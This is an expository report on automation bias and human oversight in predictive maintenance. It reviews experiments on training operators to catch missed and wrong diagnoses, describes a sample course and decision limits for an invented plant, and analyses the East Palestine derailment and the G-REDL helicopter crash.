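Software can also direct attention without recommending an action. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which some players of a game received a signal to take particular care over a move, while others received a recommended move. The recommendations improved the immediate decision more, but the signals to take care also led to stronger play in later moves. If a plant wants its operators to keep their skills, "Look at the bearing on this pump" may therefore be a better message than "replace the bearing", though the immediate decision may be less accurate.

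Leaving more of the reasoning to people doesn't always help. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills compared a medical system that recommended one diagnosis and gave reasons for it with a less automated one that let users test several hypotheses. They expected the change to affect experts and novices differently, but found no significant differences among their 21 participants, a sample too small to settle the matter. Still, the pattern of results with the less automated system led them to suspect that novices lacked the knowledge to use it well.

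### Explanation as joint work

At the pump manufacturer in Herrmann's chapter, people with different knowledge share the work of explaining an anomaly. When the detector flags one, the data analysts work out which combination of readings was decisive. The service technicians, sometimes with the engineers who develop the pumps, then judge whether that combination indicates a serious problem or a rare but normal event.

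This division of work fits what maintenance staff need to know. Pashami and colleagues list four purposes of an explanation: to locate the problem, to judge its severity and consequences, to choose among possible repairs and to find the cause. For the pump in the invented plant, an analyst could show that the peak at 177 cycles a second drove the anomaly score. A technician would know that the frequency matches the bearing and that a dry bearing can behave this way. Both would have to ask the person who greases the bearing to learn about the scaffolding.

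Once the manufacturer's team understands an anomaly, it takes steps to protect the customer's pump and may add a rule to the conventional software. When the pattern reappears, the software can display the rule that triggered the notification, so the operator doesn't need an analyst to interpret it. The technicians learn how to approach the data, and the analysts learn how the pumps work. Someone also has to explain the result to the customer in terms they can act on.

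All this takes time, which Herrmann argues management has to provide during normal work. He wants teams to develop conventions about when people may look for an explanation and for how long. A plant with 58 notifications can't hold a meeting about each one, so it could reserve joint analysis for those that the operator can't explain, those that keep returning, and those where the system's diagnosis contradicts the inspection.

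The manufacturer's arrangement is more likely to improve a check than a second signature on a work order, because the analyst and the technician contribute different evidence. To preserve that advantage, each could write down their view before they talk. Herrmann reports that the cooperation helped both groups learn, but does not report how often it led them to the right diagnosis.

Plants without data analysts would need the supplier to provide the analytical part of the explanation. A service contract could require the supplier to name the measurements the model uses, keep the recording behind each notification, and answer technicians' questions before the plant has to decide.

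## Training operators to assess notifications

An operator who knows every question in a check may still skip them on a busy shift or misread the answers. Warnings that the system makes mistakes have done little on their own in experiments. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested another approach, in which trainees work with a system while it fails.

### Misses in training

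Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support plant for a spacecraft. They excluded one from the analysis for not following the instructions. The plant normally controlled oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor failed. A diagnostic aid then sent a notification that named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The student had to carry out the steps and order the repair.

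Students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had looked at. To keep the students busy, the researchers also had them write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at random.

On the first day, all the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On the second day, they practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, it sent no notification for two of the ten faults. These students had to list the faults they noticed, and the experimenter told them after every 20 minutes how well they had done, so they could not overlook the aid's misses. For the other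 half, the aid handled all ten faults correctly.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Students who only received a warning | Students who also met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first miss in the test | 80% | 18% |
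| Failed to notice the second miss in the test | 22% | 18% |

Students counted as failing to notice if they had not reacted by the time a reading passed the outer limit of its range. The two groups hardly differed at the second miss, probably because the students who had only received a warning had by then experienced a miss too. Each group had about a dozen people, so one person changes these percentages by around nine points, but the difference at the first miss is still statistically significant.

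For a plant, this suggests that the first miss an operator encounters is the most dangerous, and that it is better to encounter it in a classroom. It is less obvious how operators should use their extra vigilance. The students could check a reading with one click, but in the invented plant, inspecting a machine that has triggered no notification costs more than it saves. Training on misses should therefore teach operators to notice signs they would come across anyway, such as a pump that has grown noisier, rather than send them on extra inspections.

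### Seeing the evidence and missing its meaning

Training on misses did not protect the students against wrong diagnoses. At the fourteenth fault, 74 percent of them ordered the wrong repair, in almost equal shares from the two groups. Both groups had experienced misses by then, so the first nine faults of the test, when only one group had seen the aid fail, give a better comparison. The groups did not differ on those faults either, and checked on average 60 percent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis.

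The students apparently judged the aid's ability to detect faults separately from its ability to identify them. This is reasonable, since a system can be good at one and poor at the other, but it means trainers cannot expect a lesson about missed faults to make operators more careful about diagnoses.

Thorough checking helped. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. Yet about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the evidence refuting it immediately beforehand.

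A fifth of that group is only three or four people, but the same thing happened in later experiments. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 56 students a revised version of the simulation. Eighteen followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, including 11 who had checked everything necessary. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid. Those who looked at the same readings and followed the aid anyway spent no extra time on them. The researchers called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They thought a misunderstanding was unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

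To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first reported the results in *Misuse of automation*. Eleven of the 88 students had followed the wrong diagnosis, six after an incomplete check and five after a complete one. Four of those five could not correctly report the evidence. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

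Because the questions came after the decision, some students may have misremembered the readings to fit it. However, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

A maintenance operator could open a vibration recording because the checklist requires it, glance at the peaks and tick the box without checking whether the recording supports the diagnosis. A course that graded operators only on whether they opened the recording would pass this operator. Operators need to practise interpreting evidence as well as collecting it. This involves working out what a reading should be if the diagnosis is right, comparing that with the actual reading, and deciding what to conclude.

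### Wrong diagnoses in training

In an earlier experiment, in 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had trained people with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses rather than one that missed faults. According to a summary by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who met these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning. They did not watch the plant any more closely while the aid reported no fault, though this second result came from an exploratory analysis. In both experiments, therefore, training improved the behaviour it targeted but not the other.

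The experiment with 88 students measured whether such experience also leads to better decisions. All had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand, and the researchers had told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. Later, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one.

Nine of the 44 students (20 percent) for whom this was the first failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (5 percent) who had already encountered one. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses had come before made no significant difference.

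After the early failure, the students' trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking even as it recovered. Over two hours they looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for students who had not met a failure, and they took no longer to decide. This suggests that plant operators can keep a habit of checking without remaining suspicious of the system. But two hours is a short time, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

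The share of students who followed the first wrong diagnosis ranged from about a fifth to three quarters across the Berlin experiments, so a plant should not use any one figure to predict how its own operators would behave.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. This seems to contradict the Berlin results, although Manzey was an author of both. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the students who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis still followed the next one. The conclusion would be wrong if it meant that training is useless.

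An experiment in Linda Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, helps explain the pessimism. In it, 144 students flew a simplified flight simulation, alone or in pairs, with an aid that prompted them to respond to gauges and points on a map. The aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

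Skitka compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second learned that they had to. The third group also had to verify the instructions, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Students who had learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those who could verify and 3.31 among those who had to. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. The word on the screen made no difference either, and none of Skitka's interventions reduced omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), a journal article by Skitka and colleagues, reports the same pattern.

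| Training | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| An order to verify every instruction (Skitka) | No effect | No significant effect |
| Explaining both kinds of error (Skitka) | No effect | Fell by about a third |
| Meeting two misses (Bahner and colleagues) | Fell from 80% to 18% at the first miss | No effect |
| Meeting wrong diagnoses (Manzey, Bahner and Hüper) | No closer watch on the plant | More thorough checks |
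| Meeting one wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Not measured | Fell from 20% to 5% |

The evidence for the pessimistic view includes a finding that a short explanation cut commission errors by a third. Students who received the explanation still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions.

General doubt about a system seems to be a poor substitute for training. In another experiment in Skitka's report, students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, below the actual 94 percent, but still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. An operator who complains that the system is always wrong may be as ready as other operators to approve its work orders.

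Skitka's results are good evidence against relying on orders and reminders, such as a poster telling operators to verify every notification. The Berlin results are good evidence that experiencing a particular kind of failure makes people less likely to make the corresponding error later the same day. Both groups tested students on unfamiliar simulations, so their results don't show how a technician with 15 years' experience would respond to the same training. They also don't show how much of the training would remain after a month.

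### Experienced professionals

Recent medical research has tested experienced people but offers less evidence about training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and a second received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

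The trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the model's age matters little because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that all the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Bad advice still affected them after 20 hours of instruction, but they might have done even worse without it.

The content of the course may also matter. The trial's entry on MedPath, a site that lists clinical trials, describes training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. If the physicians mostly learned about errors without experiencing them during training, their course resembled Skitka's explanation more than the Berlin exercises.

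Long experience helps operators assess notifications, but it isn't enough by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

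The experts were better protected than the beginners but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A run of ten correct suggestions resembles the first weeks of a well-tuned maintenance system. A plant would be taking a risk if it excused its senior technicians from training because they know the machines.

### Training people into distrust

A course can also make operators too sceptical. Reichenbach and colleagues counted how many students accepted a wrong diagnosis, but not how often students rejected a correct one. A trainee who rejected every diagnosis would have made no commission errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of how well people work with AI measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

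*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes earlier research that defines appropriate reliance as people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly. Someone can become more sceptical without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which 75 percent of the AI's advice was correct. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two thirds of those decisions rejected correct advice. They overruled 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the correct advice, which is only slightly better than overruling at random. Richer displays changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

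There is some evidence that professional experience improves people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) compared medical students and primary-care physicians who diagnosed ear infections. The index for being misled by wrong advice was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years' experience. The index for sticking to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right was 1.1 for students and 0.68 for the same group of physicians. The experienced physicians were therefore harder to mislead and also readier to accept a correction. Training for maintenance operators should aim for both improvements, and a test of that training has to measure both.

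### A sample course

The course below is for operators in the invented plant. No experiment has tested the whole course, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

| Part | What trainees do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Diagnose pumps from recordings, meter readings and logs | All the Berlin students did this, so its separate effect is unknown |
| Misses | Work through cases in which a pump is failing but the system sends nothing | Tested: fewer students overlooked the first miss |
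| Wrong diagnoses | Work through cases in which the system recommends the wrong repair | Tested: more thorough checks and fewer commission errors |
| False alarms | Find out what caused the notification | Inference |
| Standard list | Write down what each diagnosis predicts and what the readings show | Inference from the looking-but-not-seeing results |
| Feedback | Learn the true condition of the machine after each decision | Part of the training on misses, but not tested separately |
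| Repetition | Assess new cases some weeks later | Inference |

Operators most need unaided practice in the tasks that the software normally does for them. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one group of students used an aid that carried out the whole repair once they had approved it. When these students later had to manage faults by hand, they did not show the improvement that the other groups did. They did get better at diagnosing faults, which they had continued to do. They also tended to skip checks that required them to intervene in the plant. The course should therefore include such checks, for example running a pump at its usual speed for ten minutes to see whether the vibration falls.

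Practice with false alarms is the part of the training most likely to disappoint. In the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, students accepted about a third of the false alarms despite feedback after every trial. Exposure to false alarms was evidently not enough to teach students to reject them reliably, at least when checking was difficult and they had other work to do. Operators in the invented plant will also see plenty of false alarms on the job, so classroom time is better spent practising the rule that nobody rejects a notification without explaining what caused it.

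The standard list should be short and specific to each diagnosis. The students in the Berlin simulation needed two to four readings to verify most faults, and over time they stopped checking readings that were useful but not essential. The list should also include a prompt to predict what the recording will show before opening it, to discourage trainees from looking at it without taking it in.

Suppose the system reports bearing damage on the pump that turns 25 times a second. The trainee writes that a damaged ring should produce a vibration peak at 177 cycles per second, then opens the recording and finds no peak there but a large one at 25. The peak at 25 points to an unbalanced rotor, which a new bearing would not fix. In another case the pump could be running faster, so that a trainee who has memorised 177 rejects a correct notification in the classroom and can learn from the mistake.

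*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends similar exercises for clinicians: making a first assessment unaided, looking systematically for contradictions and practising with deliberately wrong AI advice. It does not test these recommendations, so they make the exercises more plausible but add no new evidence that they work.

Trainees rarely get prompt feedback on their assessments at work, but trainers can provide it using old cases in which a crew opened the machine and recorded what it found. Trainers should explain the evidence as well as the outcome, so that trainees who guess correctly don't learn to rely on guessing.

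The final test could consist of 20 new cases, with the system right in ten and wrong in ten:

- eight correct notifications
- five false alarms
- three wrong diagnoses
- two silent machines that are sound
- two silent machines with a developing fault

The trainer should report two scores out of ten, one for errors caught and one for correct output accepted, because a combined score gives 10 both to someone who always agrees with the system and to someone who always disagrees. Suppose an operator catches five errors and accepts nine correct outputs before the course, then catches nine and accepts only four afterwards. A trainer who counted only the errors caught would see an improvement, but the operator's total has fallen from 14 to 13. The change could also be expensive, since a breakdown costs the invented plant far more than an unnecessary repair.

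Trainees should know that the mix of cases is artificial. If they assume that the real system gives wrong diagnoses as often as the one in the classroom, they may learn the distrust that the course is meant to prevent. The practice sessions need only a few failures, since two misses or one wrong diagnosis were enough to change behaviour in Berlin.

The Berlin experiments do not show how often to repeat the course. The plant could retest operators on different cases after three months and use the results to choose the interval. It would have reason to repeat the course sooner if operators caught fewer errors, and to change the content if they accepted fewer correct outputs. The plant could also insert test notifications during normal work.

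To find out whether the course works, the plant could also train a randomly chosen half of its operators first and test everyone before the other half begins. With ten people in each half, the comparison would detect only a very large effect, like the one at the first miss in Berlin.

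## Authority to overrule, time to check and protection from blame

An operator who has learned to recognise a wrong diagnosis still needs permission to overrule it. Training achieves little if rejecting a notification takes three signatures, or if the shift plan leaves five minutes for a check that takes an hour. Operators also need to know what will happen to them if they make a reasonable decision and the machine breaks down anyway. If management hasn't told them, the safest course for them personally is to follow the system's recommendation, even when it is wrong for the plant.

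### Agreeing limits in advance

Each notification needs one named recipient per shift, and a substitute who gets it if the recipient does not respond in time. Sending it to a whole team is risky because everyone can assume a colleague is dealing with it. The recipient should be able to reach the machine, or at least talk to someone next to it.

Rejecting a notification and postponing a repair both leave the pump running, but they need separate rules. A rejection requires no further action, while somebody has to remember to carry out a postponed repair. How much approval either decision needs should depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Herrmann adds that contracts or laws may rule out some decisions, and management has to tell operators which ones.

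The invented plant might agree on these limits for its pumps:

| Decision | Who may make it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a pump that could hurt someone | Any employee | None; the explanation can come later |
| Check a notification | The operator on shift | Start within two hours, or at once if the notification is urgent; one hour's work, or longer if the shift leader agrees |
| Reject a notification | The operator | Only with a recorded cause; if a breakdown would cost over €20,000, a colleague who has examined the pump must agree |
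| Postpone a repair | The operator for up to seven days; the maintenance manager for longer | A date, a vibration limit and a named person |
| Run a pump with an unexplained signal, as a test | The operator, the maintenance manager and the production manager together | Written conditions |

The cost rule gives a rough limit on how long a check should take. With the plant's original system, checking first costs an average of 1,500 euros plus the cost of the check, while repairing at once costs 5,000 euros. A check is therefore worth up to 3,500 euros. If an hour of checking costs 500 euros, that allows seven hours, so an operator can spend a second hour tracing an odd signal without wasting the plant's money. With the improved system, which is right 65 percent of the time, even a free check would cost more than repairing at once if it missed 5 percent of faults. Extra time would then be worthwhile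 only if it made the check more accurate.

The shift plan also has to include time for these checks. Checking 58.5 notifications for an hour each takes more than one person's working week. If the plan doesn't allow for that, operators will have to take the time from production, and their supervisors will have a reason to object to every check.

### A test in which the plant ignores a notification

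Sometimes a check finds neither damage nor a cause for the signal. Suppose a pump that normally vibrates at 2.6 millimetres per second has settled at 3.4 and triggers a notification every week. The operator has inspected it and found nothing, but can't reject the notification under the agreed limits because nobody has explained the signal. A repair would cost 5,000 euros and might replace an undamaged bearing. The plant could instead keep the pump running and see what happens.

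In the invented plant, a check that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault from 15 percent to about 0.9 percent. If a breakdown costs 100,000 euros, running the pump would then cost about 900 euros on average. If the plant allows such tests only on pumps with a standby, where a breakdown costs 20,000 euros, the average falls to about 180 euros.

The operator and the two managers sign the conditions before the test begins:

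- Nobody could get hurt if the pump failed, and the standby pump has started successfully that day.
- A spare bearing and a repair crew are available on every shift.
- The operator measures the vibration once a shift and stops the pump if it passes 4.0.
- The test ends at the next planned stop, 14 days away, when a crew opens the pump whatever the readings have been.
- The maintenance budget pays for any breakdown, not the budget of the operator's shift.

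Opening the pump is essential, since a bearing can last two weeks with a growing crack. If the bearing is sound, the plant has good reason to raise that pump's limit and save 26,000 euros a year in weekly checks. One test would not justify raising the limit on all the other pumps.

Suppose the bearing seizes on the ninth night, although the operator took every reading and all were below 4.0. The operator is not to blame, and the three people who signed share responsibility for the decision. The review should examine why the readings did not reveal the fault and whether one reading per shift was too few. The protection would not apply if the operator had invented the last two readings. If a supervisor had sent the operator to another line, so the operator missed those readings, the review should cover the supervisor's instruction and the staffing.

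About one such test in 111 would end in a breakdown even if everyone decided well, and a manager who judged decisions by their results would punish the operator for bad luck. The same manager would approve of an operator who ignored a notification without checking, provided no breakdown followed. In the invented plant, 85 percent of operators who did this would avoid a breakdown.

### Key users or operators

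At the chassis plant, managers and operators disagreed about who should be allowed to change the system. Middle managers expected many notifications to be inaccurate or not worth the cost of acting on, so they accepted that somebody would have to keep adjusting the system. According to Herrmann, they considered allowing only a few key users to do this. The key users would also assign and schedule each maintenance task, and nobody could postpone a task or pass it on without their permission.

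The managers feared that operators would adjust the system to give themselves less work. Herrmann describes this as an assumption and gives no case in which it happened, but operators do have an incentive to do it. In the invented plant, an operator who raises a limit saves an hour for each notification this prevents, while the plant pays for any breakdown that follows. Even an honest operator who has inspected the same pump ten times and found no fault may believe that the limit is too low, and may be wrong the eleventh time. Central control would also show who had changed what.

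The operators replied that key users might not know the peculiarities of each machine well enough. Interviewees also worried that key users would have too much to do and would decide out of mistrust instead of expertise. The workload is a serious objection, since a key user who spent 15 minutes on each of the invented plant's notifications would need nearly 15 hours.

Key users would also be biased. They might leave limits too low because they don't have to walk to the pump when an alarm is false, and because people will remember who raised the limit before a breakdown. Operators who get too many false alarms can respond by closing notifications unread, which has much the same effect as raising the limit, except that nobody records it.

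Under the alternative Herrmann describes, the people who run and repair a machine could propose a change and try it immediately. A team of experienced operators, foremen and specialised workshops would then discuss it, review past cases and decide whether to make it permanent. Herrmann considers this closer to the aims of human-centred AI because it uses more of the staff's experience. He acknowledges that decisions could become informal and hard to follow, and that management might see this as a loss of control. He does not compare how many breakdowns the two arrangements prevent. The managers were only considering their plan, and all the evidence about the dispute comes from four interviews.

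A plant could answer much of both objections by separating trial changes from permanent ones. The operator could change a limit for two weeks, after which the old limit would return automatically. During the trial, the software would record the notifications that the old limit would have produced but would not send them. A key user who does none of the inspections on that machine would then review the record with the operator and decide whether to keep the change. The record would give the managers evidence for their fear if any of the unsent notifications pointed to real faults, and would give the operator evidence for the new limit if all of them were false alarms. On machines whose failure could injure someone, the key user should also approve the trial before it starts.

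### East Palestine, 2023

Two transport accidents, one involving a railway and the other a helicopter, show how much depends on such arrangements. The railway's system compared bearing temperatures with fixed limits and simple trend rules, and the helicopter's used magnetic detectors and vibration thresholds. Neither system used machine learning, but the people who received the notifications still had to decide what they meant and what to do.

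On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024), a sound bearing usually runs 20 to 25°F hotter than the surrounding air. Infrared detectors beside the track measured the failing bearing three times in the last 70 minutes or so:

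| Time | Detector | Temperature above the air | Who received a notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | Nobody |
| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | The railway's monitoring desk |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | The desk and, by radio, the train crew |

The crew heard the radio message at 8:53, when the engineer was already slowing for a red signal. The bearing failed about a minute later. Thirty-eight cars derailed, three tank cars carrying hazardous materials broke open, and the fire forced about 2,100 residents out of their homes for five days.

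The Salem reading was well below 170°F, the lowest fixed limit for a hot bearing, but the system also checked for sudden rises and notified the desk of a temperature spike. One analyst, working a 12-hour shift from home, was covering the whole Norfolk Southern network. The analyst was dealing with three higher-priority notifications about other trains and did not notice this one. PBS reports that the analyst had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks and would run to get lunch and hurry back to the screen.

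Under the railway's procedures, only a rising trend across several detectors required anyone to stop or inspect the train. After a single elevated reading, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre. The procedures set no deadline for these steps and included no instructions for how the centre should handle the email. PBS reports that no action would have followed even if the analyst had seen the notification. That is probably overstated, because a conversation with the crew could have led them to stop.

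The analyst seems to have lacked time more than authority. An analyst who saw and questioned the notification would have had 39 minutes to act. The bearing had become 65°F hotter between two detectors, and the next automatic measurement was 19 miles away. Staff at the desk were used to stopping trains on their own analysis. Railway Age lists 876 occasions, apparently all in 2022, when they stopped a train before an alarm because of trend analysis, and 158 when that analysis led to the removal of a car. That is more than two stops a day, most of which did not end with a removal.

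The analyst never saw the notification and so could not question it. Only the railway could put a second person on the desk, set a deadline for responding, pass unanswered notifications to somebody else or send them straight to the crew. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident, and that a compulsory stop after the Salem notification might have revealed the failing bearing. By the time of the PBS report, Norfolk Southern had put two people on duty and was trying to increase that to three.

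Better staffing would not have corrected the measurement. Fortune (2024) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the Salem reading inaccurate, and that surveillance footage showed fire under the car as it passed through the town. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* cites the difficulty of measuring heat inside a bearing, along with the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors. The Federal Railroad Administration's tests found that the detectors worked as designed, so the design could understate the danger. The analyst could not have checked the reading against the footage, because the railway neither owned the cameras nor had access to them.

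### Helicopter G-REDL, 2009

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor gearbox of G-REDL, a Super Puma helicopter, broke apart over the North Sea. All 16 people on board died, FlightGlobal reports. Jarvis and Sleight investigated for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, and their *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in a gear.

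Magnetic detectors in the gearbox caught metal particles in the oil and registered the contact. On 24 March the monitoring system recorded 667 such contacts, but the computer on the ground displayed no notification, apparently because the data card had not closed properly. The next day, 36 flying hours before the crash, an engineer at Bond Offshore Helicopters removed a detector and found a metal particle 2.88 millimetres long.

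The engineers took the particle seriously enough to plan a replacement gearbox. They had also noticed an odd vibration trend in another gear, so they telephoned the manufacturer, Eurocopter. The two companies later gave different accounts of the conversation. Eurocopter's specialist believed the particles came from another part of the gearbox, and the company assumed Bond had already done what the maintenance manual required. Bond's engineers assumed Eurocopter's email listed everything they had to do. As a result, nobody did the inspection in the manual, which required removing the part of the gearbox that contained the gear and looking for more particles on a ring of magnets inside.

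The engineers used a general guide to identify the particle and concluded that it was silver or cadmium plating, which the guide listed as unimportant. The particle had come from the gear that later failed. They drained and filtered the oil, found nothing else and cancelled the replacement. As a precaution, they examined the detectors each time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. They chose to do these checks themselves, and the checks were less formal than the "close monitoring" that the manual would have required for a steel particle. The checks showed nothing for 31 flying hours.

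That result did not rule out gear damage, because the uninspected magnets could trap debris from the gear before it reached the oil filter or the detector in the main part of the gearbox. The detector near the gear registered particles again about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but the system recorded the detections without displaying them to the pilots.

An engineer who asked why Eurocopter's email did not mention the manual's inspection might have uncovered the misunderstanding. Jarvis and Sleight think the magnets may have held more particles, and finding them might have led to a more accurate judgement of the gearbox. But correctly identifying the one known particle would not have grounded the helicopter. The manual allowed flying to continue under close monitoring if the particles covered less than 50 square millimetres, and this one covered about two.

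The engineers also had the authority to decide whether the gearbox was fit for service without consulting Eurocopter. Jarvis and Sleight think the engineers would probably have followed the manual if they had found only the particle. The vibration trend, which turned out to be an error in the ground computer, made the problem look complex enough to call the manufacturer and so helped to draw them away from the right check.

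Other safeguards were beyond any engineer's control. Bond has since required staff to confirm technical telephone calls in writing, listing the findings, the work done and the relevant manual sections. Eurocopter revised the guide to identifying particles. Jarvis and Sleight also recommended that the detector near the gear have a cockpit display, which only the manufacturer could provide.

### Reporting without punishment

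The railway analyst told investigators about overlooking the notification, and the helicopter engineers explained how they had classified the particle. A plant needs its staff to be just as open about small mistakes, long before an accident. The evidence that protection from blame encourages this openness comes mainly from aviation and hospitals, not from predictive maintenance.

In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network, describes how reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Reporting was also compulsory under the new system, so protection may not explain the whole increase. The figures do not measure whether flying became safer.

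In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the management researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing units and found that the better-led ones had higher rates of detected drug errors. She attributed this to staff being more willing to discuss mistakes, rather than making more of them. A plant that introduces protection from blame should likewise expect more reports of wrongly rejected notifications at first. If managers treated that increase as a decline in performance, staff would soon stop reporting.

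Edmondson later studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company, in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Psychological safety is the shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or contradicting a supervisor. Teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, such as asking for feedback and discussing mistakes, and teams that did so performed better. These findings are correlations, and success may also make a team feel safe, but they still support Herrmann's point that operators need to know their supervisors will welcome a challenge to the system.

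Protection from blame can have limits. The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish people for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. The invented plant similarly protects an operator who followed the conditions of a test, but not one who made up readings. For cases in between, the safety researcher James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training would have acted the same way in that situation. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent similar mistakes.

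### When oversight shifts the blame

Giving operators authority can also give management somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

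A questioning culture could expose operators to more blame. Once a plant has told its operators to question notifications, a manager can respond to any breakdown by saying the operator should have questioned the notification. The Federal Railroad Administration named the railway's procedures and staffing as possible contributors to the derailment, which could easily have been blamed on a distracted analyst.

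In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let the institutions that chose them avoid responsibility. Green wants an institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

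Green's argument applies less strongly to an operator who can open a pump and inspect the bearing than to an official who must predict someone's behaviour, but it applies fully to a supervisor who approves automatic work orders from a screen. A plant could test the supervisor's review before relying on it by including orders known to be wrong in a trial and counting how many the supervisor rejects. If the supervisor approves most of them, the plant should not count the approval as a safeguard or hold the supervisor responsible for the errors that get through.

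### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A company using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The supplier must design the system so that these people can disregard or override its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

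These duties probably do not apply to most predictive maintenance in factories. Threshold rules that staff write themselves, like those at the chassis plant, are unlikely to count as AI under the Act. A learned model can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component, such as in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain machinery. A model that only helps to time bearing replacements more cheaply would not normally be high-risk. A system could also become high-risk if a plant used it to evaluate employees, for example by scoring operators on how often they overrule it.

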